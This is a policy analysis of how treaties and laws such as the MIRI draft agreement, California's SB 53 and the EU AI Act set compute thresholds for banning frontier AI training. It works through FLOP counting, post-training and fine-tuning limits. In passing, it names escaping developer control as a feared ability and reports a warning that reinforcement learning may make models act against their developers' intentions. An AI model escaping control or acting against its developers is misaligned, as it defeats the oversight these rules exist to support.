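# Defining prohibited frontier AI development when capability comes from fine-tuning, distillation, inference and agent software

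## How AI capability is made and what a ban must define

Frontier AI development means building AI models that match or surpass the most capable existing ones. Several proposed international agreements would prohibit it except where the parties permit and supervise it. Such a prohibition needs a threshold that engineers can check before starting a project and inspectors can apply afterwards. Most drafts, including the model treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team published in November 2025 (the MIRI draft agreement), base the threshold on the amount of computation used in training. The definition is hard to write because a large training run is only one way to get a more capable model.

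Limits of this kind became a political issue in 2026. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 of them had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets "pacing" as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models.

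UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on 23 November for a multilateral framework on AI risk within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A day later he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The heads of Nvidia and Meta would rather press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Even if governments agreed to set common baselines, someone would still need to define them.

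### From raw text to a working agent

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training adjusts these numbers. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) divides a model's life into pre-training, post-training and deployment. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters can show what each stage requires.

Pre-training comes first. The developer gathers an enormous amount of text, filters it, and splits it into tokens, which are pieces of text a little shorter than an English word on average. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts every parameter slightly to make the predictions more accurate. The remaining error is called the model's "loss". Suppose the imaginary model trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes thousands of specialised chips running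 together for weeks. The resulting model has broad knowledge and continues text well, but it follows instructions badly.

Post-training is all the training after pre-training, and it changes the model's parameters again. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. RL needs problems with checkable answers more than it needs text, and it can use a lot of chip time because the model has to produce many attempts.

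The amount of computation used in post-training, relative to pre-training, has changed quickly. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) wrote that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation as pre-training, with 14% the highest figure they knew of for a large model, and recommended leaving it out of the count. In October 2025, Ord cited reports that xAI had used roughly as much computation on RL as on pre-training for Grok 4. Post-training can still use relatively little computation, but drafters can no longer assume this when deciding whether a clause can ignore it.

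A model's parameters stay fixed in deployment. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference, and it uses chip time on every request. Most serious use now adds an agent scaffold, which is ordinary software around the model. The scaffold gives the model a task, carries out the commands the model writes (such as a web search or a code test), saves notes, and feeds the results back for the next step. It may also split the job among several copies of the model. Building the scaffold requires programming effort, and running it requires computation. With the same parameters, the system can finish work that the bare model could not manage in a single reply.

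These stages can overlap. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of an earlier model, o1. Those runs would have been inference done for the purpose of training, so a clause that counts only the operations that update parameters would leave them out.

The terminology can also mislead. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, groups fine-tuning with teaching a model to use tools, and cites work that classes scaffolding and prompting methods as "post-training enhancements". Strictly speaking, post-training changes a model's parameters, which scaffolding does not do. A treaty that used the looser phrase would therefore regulate software too, perhaps unintentionally.

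### Two rules of thumb

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer chip. Total FLOP measures how much computation a job took, while FLOP per second measures how fast the hardware is. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled and the rate to its speed. Inspectors who find a fast cluster of chips know how fast it can compute, but not how much computation it has done.

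Training a model costs about

6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. To process one token, the chip does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about twice as many, or another 4. For the imaginary model, with 10¹¹ parameters and 10¹³ tokens, the total is 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

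An Nvidia H100, the usual reference chip, can perform at most about 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Training runs reach only part of that speed. At 40% of it, 10,000 H100s would finish the run in about 18 days. Heim and Koessler assume a rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they call optimistic. At that price, the run would cost around $7.6 million, excluding salaries, failed runs and post-training.

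Running a model skips the adjustment step, so it costs about

2 × parameters for each token.

The imaginary model uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. An agent that processes 5 million tokens on a long programming job uses 10¹⁸ FLOP, which takes about 42 minutes on one H100 at the same 40% utilization.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and both formulas count only these active parameters. They would give the same two answers as above for a model with a trillion parameters in total and 100 billion active. A limit written in total parameters would treat the two models very differently, even though their estimated computation is the same.

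Both formulas are approximations that leave out, for instance, the extra computation needed for very long inputs. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the formulas give 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP for training and 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token of use. These results are close to the figures Pistillo and colleagues cite, 3 × 10²³ and 3 × 10¹¹.

Because the training formula multiplies by 6 and the inference formula by 2, a model of any size has used as much computation in use as in pre-training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For the imaginary model, that is 30 trillion tokens, which a popular product can easily pass. Pistillo and colleagues say that total inference can exceed training computation by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for systems deployed at scale. A data centre may therefore keep all its chips busy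 without ever having trained a model.

### Why agreements regulate a proxy

People fear what an AI model might be able to do, such as break into computer networks, help make a biological weapon, or escape its developer's control. A ban on development is hard to define by these abilities, because it has to apply before the model exists and nobody can reliably predict what a given training run will produce.

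Developers can partly forecast a model's capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the computation spent on pre-training and the resulting loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. He also points out that loss does not depend on the RL stage at all, so a forecast based on it leaves out the stage where the developer teaches the model to solve science problems and write code.

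The link between loss and particular abilities is even looser. Heim and Koessler describe cases where loss improves gradually but an ability seems to jump. This is partly an effect of measurement, since people care whether a mathematical answer is exactly right and a near miss scores nothing. On some tasks, performance fell as models got larger, then improved. Whether an ability leads to harm depends on things outside the model, including who wants to misuse it, whether defenders benefit from AI more than attackers do, and how well a society copes with accidents. Heim and Koessler call training computation a "very crude proxy" for risk because the links from computation to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to risk are all loose.

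Regulators often use proxies, which are things they can measure in place of things they care about but cannot measure in time. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, puts special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, without first requiring proof that a particular platform did harm. A compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a run must be reported, approved or stopped, is also a proxy.

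A ban relies on compute as a proxy much more heavily than a reporting duty does. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an initial filter for picking out models for closer study. They argue that cruder proxies should carry less costly and less definitive requirements, and a prohibition is about as definitive as a requirement gets. They also hold that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. A higher threshold makes sense for catching fewer harmless projects, but it also allows more dangerous ones to fall below it. An agreement could ease the problem by letting developers above the threshold apply to the sanctioned regime, so that the threshold would again serve partly as a filter.

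Lifland and colleagues think regulating risk directly would be ideal. They sketch a rule under which independent assessors estimate the danger from each company's work and the government caps it, for instance at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. They describe their other options, such as requiring companies to use a minimum share of their chips to serve customers, as imperfect proxies for lowering risk. Yet they would start with these simpler options, because risk assessment is subjective and a malicious or incompetent government could abuse it. Their concern is about a government supervising its own companies. The problem seems considerably worse in an agreement between rival states, since each would have reason to dispute the other's estimates.

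### What the line can miss, and five tests for it

There are four routes to a more capable model that a limit on large training runs can miss.

- A developer can take an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and improve it by fine-tuning or RL, paying only for the added training.
- A developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, and so acquire ability that someone else's training run paid for.
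- A user can spend more computation on each task when running a model, which is called inference scaling.
- An engineer can write a better agent scaffold around a model whose parameters never change.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates from 2023 that enhancements after pre-training can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation. At the top of that range, the imaginary model, trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would perform like one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶. Its own training computation is below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, but its performance would match that of a model above the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2023 US executive order, since revoked. The estimates are old and the multiplier surely varies by task, but even a fivefold gain would make the model equivalent to one above the EU's threshold.

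Heim and Koessler list six features that make training computation useful to regulators. For a prohibition, these reduce to five tests that a better line should pass.

1. *It tracks danger.* Models above the line should be more dangerous than models below it, and this should stay true as methods improve.
2. *Developers can know it in advance.* They should be able to work out, before spending the money, which side of the line a project falls on. Training computation passes, because the first formula needs only the planned size of the model and of its dataset.
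3. *Outsiders can check it.* Ideally they can do so without seeing the code, the data or the parameters, which companies and states will want to protect. A firm that rents out chips can often see how much computation a customer used without seeing what it was for.
4. *It is hard to game.* The easiest way to get under the line should be to build a less capable model. With methods held fixed, a developer who cuts training computation gives up capability, whereas one who wants a lower score on a particular benchmark may be able to arrange it at little cost.
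5. *It spares harmless work.* Universities, hospitals and small companies should rarely come near it. Heim and Koessler estimate about $7 million in chip rental for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, which keeps most of them out for now, although computation keeps getting cheaper.

Heim and Koessler do not count better algorithms as gaming, because they see a developer who reaches the same capability with less computation as benefiting from ordinary progress in the field. That distinction is reasonable for judging whether a company acted in bad faith. It is of little use under a ban, because a model below the threshold is equally dangerous whether its developer was evading the rule or just had better methods.

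The tests also involve a trade-off. Testing a finished model's abilities tracks danger much better than counting operations does, but it requires a finished model and often access to details that its owner wants to keep secret. Counting operations can be done early and from outside. Heim and Koessler expect some trade-off of this sort with any metric. A threshold set slightly too low would make a harmless project file some paperwork under a reporting rule, but would stop the project under a prohibition. A prohibition with a threshold set too high would allow the kind of model the agreement exists to prevent.

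## Setting a training-compute limit and counting toward it

The MIRI draft agreement is useful for learning the standard clause because it states each part and gives reasons for its numbers. It appears, with commentary, in an appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). Article II defines the terms, Article IV limits training, and Article V specifies where the parties must keep large groups of chips. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need further study, so a drafter can use the structure without accepting the values.

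### The unit and the training run

The draft counts FLOP, and chips can perform these operations on numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits. The shorter formats are faster but less precise. A developer training at 8-bit precision might argue that each operation should count as only half of a 16-bit one. Article II rules this out by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

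Suppose a run takes 8 × 10²³ operations, and the parties convert between formats by bit length, as the draft does when it rates chips. At 8-bit precision, the 16-bit equivalent is 4 × 10²³, so the actual number counts because it is higher. At 32-bit precision, the equivalent is 1.6 × 10²⁴, so the run counts as twice its actual operations. It seems right not to lower the count for low precision, since a model trained at 8 bits can be about as capable as one trained at 16. But the draft doesn't specify the conversion for training runs, so a technical annex would have to specify it.

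A "training run" is any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, self-play and large searches for good training settings. Running a finished model or building an agent scaffold does not count, because neither changes the parameters.

The draft unusually extends "post-training" to include any training of a model that existed before the agreement came into force, even if that training looks exactly like more pre-training. Every existing model therefore falls under the separate post-training limit from the first day.

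Scher and colleagues concede that the draft's definition of AI is so broad that it might include spellcheckers. They chose a broad definition because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to look for techniques the ban didn't cover. Under Article II, if a developer breaks the training limits without authorization, the parties assume that the aim was superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove a motive.

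### The reporting band and the ban

Article IV lets developers do training runs below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. They must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP beforehand and get approval, and runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal. Post-training runs are illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

The formula 6 × parameters × tokens estimates a model's training compute, which determines which rules apply to it. A model with 1 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion training tokens takes 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, just inside the free zone. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and would have needed approval. The hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model from the previous section would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the ban threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, an existing Chinese open-weight model, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the threshold.

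The ban is deliberately set below the state of the art because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and to leave a margin for better methods. The post-training limit is lower because of the models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them have public parameters. The parties cannot stop people from running these models, but they can try to stop anyone from modifying them heavily. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 10²³ FLOP is enough for about 167 billion tokens of further training, a sixtieth of the hypothetical model's pre-training data.

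An earlier version of the treaty, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same limits in its Article IV, but its procedure is much less demanding. Developers report to an agency called the ISIA, and a run is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend this deadline. The agency keeps what it learns confidential unless it finds a violation.

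The revised text replaces the ISIA with a Coalition Technical Body and no longer treats silence as approval. Inspectors representing the United States and China must be present at the training facility and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research elsewhere. The technical body passes information about declared runs to both governments.

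This is a big change because a slow or hostile inspector stops the work under the new text, whereas a slow agency lost its chance to object under the old one. Washington and Beijing can each hold up the other's laboratories. The requirement also looks out of proportion to the size of the projects. At the rental price and utilization used for the imaginary model ($1.80 per chip-hour and 40%), a 10²² FLOP run costs about $13,000. A university department spending that much would need American and Chinese inspectors on site.

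The draft partly remedies this by letting the technical body exempt activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, or presume approval for them. The body can also let exempted projects exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. The earlier version required a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council for an exemption, while the revised version lets any council member veto one. With the reporting threshold at 10²² FLOP, the parties would probably have to grant thousands of exemptions or raise the threshold.

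### Turning a speed limit into a time limit

A limit on total operations is hard to enforce on chips that inspectors never see. Article V therefore requires the parties to keep every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect their machines, or if they work together on a job.

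The revised text covers any cluster that exceeds either 15,824 trillion FLOP per second or 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the totals for 16 H100s. *Article II* in *If Anyone Builds It* had only the speed limit, so someone could have kept 64 chips unmonitored if each had an H100's memory and a quarter of its speed. Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to make it harder to train a model across many small, separate clusters.

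The cap on speed works by making large runs take too long. The time for a run is

total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization).

Sixteen H100s deliver 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second at full speed, which gives these times:

| Training run | Full speed | 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | 7 days | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban) | 73 days | 6 months |
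| 10²⁴ FLOP (training ban) | 2 years | 5 years |

The cap protects the main ban well, because few developers would spend five years training a model that was already mediocre when they started. It protects the post-training ban much less, because a patient group with half a million dollars of hardware could reach 10²³ FLOP in six months without using a monitored facility. It hardly protects the reporting threshold, which depends on people obeying it.

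The times in the table assume 16-bit precision. An H100 runs about twice as fast at 8 bits, and the draft counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so using 8-bit precision would halve all the times. Reaching the limit for the post-training ban would then take about three months at 40% utilization.

### Where other proposals draw the line

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI development internationally. Only four set thresholds, because the others concentrate on how to verify an agreement. The four are the MIRI draft and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre). The table gives their figures, with hardware speeds converted to H100s.

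| Proposal | Training ban | Post-training ban | Hardware ban | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | None | 10²² FLOP; 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | None | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | None | 10²⁰ FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) |

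The proposed compute limits differ by a factor of a thousand. On the same assumptions as before, renting chips for the smallest prohibited training run would cost about $1.3 million under the MIRI draft and $1.3 billion under Miotti's or Aguirre's proposal. Supporters of a ban on frontier development evidently disagree a great deal about where the frontier is, or about how much margin to leave.

Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals both set the training-compute limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, but their hardware caps differ. A cluster at Miotti's cap would need more than three years at full speed to reach that total, or about eight years at 40% utilization. Almost nobody would attempt a run that long, so the hardware cap would be the limit in practice. A cluster at Aguirre's cap would need 116 days at full speed, or under ten months at 40% utilization. A run of that length is feasible, so inspectors would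 have to track the total compute used.

The MIRI draft is the only proposal with a separate ban for post-training. Miotti and colleagues require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capability, and set no FLOP threshold. Their rule tracks the danger more closely than a compute limit does, but someone has to decide whether a modification increases capability, perhaps before anyone has made it.

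### What goes into the count

A number such as 10²⁴ means little until the parties agree on what to add up. Imagine a developer who plans a model with 20 billion parameters and 7 trillion training tokens. Pre-training will take 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (7 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, safely under the MIRI ban. The whole project involves more computation than that:

| Item | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
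| Pre-training | 8.4 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Post-training | 0.9 × 10²³ | 9.3 × 10²³ |
| Steps repeated after hardware failures | 0.8 × 10²³ | 1.01 × 10²⁴ |
| Small trial runs | 0.5 × 10²³ | 1.06 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating synthetic training data | 2 × 10²³ | 1.26 × 10²⁴ |

Depending on the counting rule, this project is either comfortably legal or a quarter over the limit.

*Later training.* Articles II and IV of the MIRI draft apply their limits to each run, and neither has a rule for adding successive runs together. Read literally, they permit both the pre-training and the post-training here, since each is under its own limit. They would also seem to permit a second post-training run of 9 × 10²² FLOP, and a third. The parties might reject that reading, but a developer could still try to rely on it because the text doesn't rule it out.

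California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) covers "frontier models", which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies, according to the law as quoted in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A company that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning has built a frontier model, though neither stage would qualify alone. The law counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching number formats.

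*Repeated steps.* Chips fail often during a long run. After a failure, the training software goes back to the last saved copy of the model and repeats the lost work. The discarded operations contributed nothing to the finished model, which is a reason not to count them. But an inspector may see only how long the chips were busy, and would have to trust the developer's logs about which work was discarded. Counting everything is easier to check, although the developer then can't know the total in advance. In the example, hardware failures are enough to push a lawful plan over the limit. A clause that counts repeated steps should probably require developers to leave a margin and stop at the limit.

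Before a large run, developers test settings, called hyperparameters, on smaller models. Suppose this developer does 50 trials of 10²¹ FLOP each, all far below the MIRI reporting line. The draft's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", so an inspector could treat the 50 trials as a single run of 5 × 10²² FLOP and ask why nobody reported it. The draft does not say how big a search has to be to count as large-scale.

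*Synthetic data.* The developer in the example had an existing model with 100 billion parameters write 1 trillion of the training tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, this took 2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice as much as the post-training. Generating the data updated no parameters, so the MIRI definition and the wording of SB 53 both seem to exclude it. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lists synthetic data generation with pre-training and fine-tuning among the activities that count toward its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Whether to count the computation used to train the model that wrote the data is a separate question, best treated with distillation.

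Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the EU's rules for general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

A drafter could close most of these gaps by counting every operation that a developer performs to train a model or any earlier version of it, including repeated steps, discarded runs and the generation of training data. The phrase "that a developer performs" excludes training done by others. Otherwise, the original training of a large open-weight model would put anyone who downloaded it over a 10²⁴ ban before they started. Because the count excludes that original training, existing models need their own limit, which the 10²³ post-training ban provides.

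California may soon change these definitions. From 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update them. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can check it. In November 2026 the state government also proposed mandatory standards, independent testing throughout training, emergency shutdown powers, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its successors. None of the recommendations listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would change the 10²⁶ threshold.

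### Whether computation still tracks the frontier

Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the resulting model can do, but they chose a compute limit because abilities are hard to predict, while computing operations are relatively easy to define and measure. They also point to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit is less open to dispute than words like "large" or "dangerous". Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on similar grounds, but only as a first filter.

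The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. She argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that nobody knows enough about which abilities appear at which scale to justify a threshold. Smaller models have repeatedly outperformed larger, older ones, so a fixed limit can catch an obsolete model and miss a dangerous new one.

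On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some used considerably less. That count includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used and that many recent gains came from better algorithms.

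Most of those models would therefore not count as frontier models under SB 53, a law that Anthropic supported. McCandlish said the 10²⁶ threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, outside the rules. The disclosure also means that the two proposals that would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP would not have prohibited the models at the frontier in 2026, which used at most a tenth of that compute. The proposals' licensing rules, which start at 10²⁵ FLOP, would have had to regulate those models instead.

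The commenter backslashN considered the disclosure bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying computation, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covered only "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods cut the requirement to a third, in which case matching it would still take 10²⁶. The amount of compute required matters a lot for enforcement because, at 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s need about ten months for 10²⁶ FLOP and one month for 10²⁵.

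The evidence so far counts against high thresholds much more than low ones. Nothing in the statement suggests that anyone has trained a frontier model with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI limit. But Scher and colleagues warn that their plan depends on powerful models continuing to need a lot of computation, and that the plan gets weaker the longer governments wait.

Anthropic called the 10²⁶ threshold a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵ for large developers, IT之家 reported. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

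David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a 10²⁵ cutoff a few days before the disclosure. He said it was about 100 times below the 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models, and that the costs could hurt smaller developers and help the richest laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's figures weaken the first objection, since most of its 2026 models were either below the proposed cutoff or less than ten times above it. The concern about smaller developers still has some force, because a well-funded start-up can afford a 10²⁵ run. Limiting the rule to large developers, as Anthropic suggests, would spare such a company the paperwork. A ban could not make the same exception, because a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's.

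## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on existing models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model benefits from all the computation its developer used to train it. Under a ban, whether that person can legally modify the model depends on how much they can change it before the result counts as a new model.

### How much further training can add

Some of the best evidence comes from models that predicted text about equally well after pre-training but ended up with very different abilities. Kaplan compared several of them in December 2026 using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The table gives the figures as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Lower loss means better text prediction, but each company measures loss on its own data, so losses can be compared only within a company.

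| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4.5 had clearly better pre-training than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. o3 scored 22 points higher with almost no improvement in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

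RL probably doesn't account for all of the 22-point gain. OpenAI's o1 and o3 write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so part of their advantage comes from extra computation at inference, which RL trained them to use well. OpenAI may also have improved its data and methods between the models, and equal losses don't prove that two models share a pre-trained base. But even half of the 22 points would match the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

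The wider trend is consistent with this. The best score on the public version of the index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the change roughly coincided with reasoning models and more RL. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that still gets new posts, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help build new models, but nostalgebraist suspects the reason is that Anthropic adopted large-scale RL later than OpenAI. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

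The amount of computation behind such gains varies enormously. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 worked solutions. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. That is about 10¹⁹ FLOP at 40% utilization, and renting the chips would cost about $12 at the price used earlier. The original model had solved 8 of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The new one, called s1, solved 15, or 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer. Thirty problems is a small test. The worked solutions also came from a stronger Google model, so s1 is partly a case of distillation. Most of its mathematical ability must already have been in the original model, since 1,000 examples are too few to teach much mathematics.

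DeepSeek's R1 took far more compute. The company applied RL to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, and R1 solved 80% of the problems from the same competition, while V3 solved 39%. DeepSeek later reported using about 147,000 chip-hours for R1 and a precursor, R1-Zero. The chips were H800s, which compute as fast as H100s, so at 40% utilization the total was about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 7% of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues estimate for V3.

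xAI's Grok 4 is at the expensive end, with RL that reportedly used about as much computation as its pre-training. Ord puts the post-training at roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $126 million in rented compute, and finds that performance doesn't seem to have improved much. Ord suggests that RL may be extremely inefficient for frontier models. Pre-training gives a model feedback on every token, but in RL it may generate thousands of tokens to learn only whether its final answer was right.

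Of these three projects, the one that used the least compute nearly doubled a test score, while the one that used the most, ten million times as much, may have gained little. The projects differ in too many ways for a fair comparison of methods, but they show that post-training compute is a poor guide to how much a model has improved. A limit on post-training compute can stop projects like Grok 4's, but realistically not projects like s1.

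Leaving post-training out of an agreement would be worse. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that companies that limit only pre-training will put more effort into RL, which may carry a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

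### Counting the operations

A clause on post-training has to settle two counting questions that hardly arise in pre-training. The examples below use a hypothetical open model with 300 billion active parameters, trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

In RL, a model first writes attempts and then learns from them. Writing costs about 2 operations per parameter per token, and learning costs about 6. For this model, an attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write and 1.8 × 10¹⁶ to learn from. Suppose the developer generates eight attempts at each problem and trains only on the best one. Each problem then costs

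8 × (6 × 10¹⁵) + 1.8 × 10¹⁶ = 6.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

A limit of 10²³ FLOP allows RL on about 1.5 million problems if it counts both the model's attempts and the learning from them, but 5.6 million if it counts only the learning. In the second case, the developer actually uses 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The MIRI draft's definition of a training run includes RL, which seems to cover the attempts. A drafter should state explicitly that the attempts count, because much of the computation in RL is ordinary inference, which a developer could try to declare separately.

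The other question is how to count training that uses adapters. Many developers freeze the original parameters and train a small set of new ones, the adapter, alongside them, which saves memory. The chips still run the whole model, so each token takes about 4 operations per parameter instead of 6. But a developer could claim that the original model never changed and that it trained only a tiny new one. If inspectors applied the formula to the adapter alone, with perhaps 1 billion parameters, they would get a figure 200 times too low. The clause should treat the model and its adapter as one model and count every operation the chips perform, including those on frozen parameters.

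### Four ways to write the limit

The MIRI draft limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP, whatever the size of the original model. For the imaginary model, this limit is a thousandth of the original computation and allows about 56 billion tokens of further training.

The European Commission's guidelines set the limit at a third of the original model's training compute, or about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the imaginary model. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP when the original model counts as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP when it doesn't. A company that modifies the imaginary model without knowing its training compute would therefore have a limit of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a company that knows it.

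The parties could keep a *running total*, adding each new run to all the computation already used on the model, no matter who used it. This works well for new models that start below the limit, because it stops a developer from relabelling the end of pre-training as a separate project. Existing models are harder to cover this way. The imaginary model has already used 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times a 10²⁴ limit, so even a $12 fine-tune would be illegal. If the limit were 10²⁷, anyone could add 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nine times the original computation.

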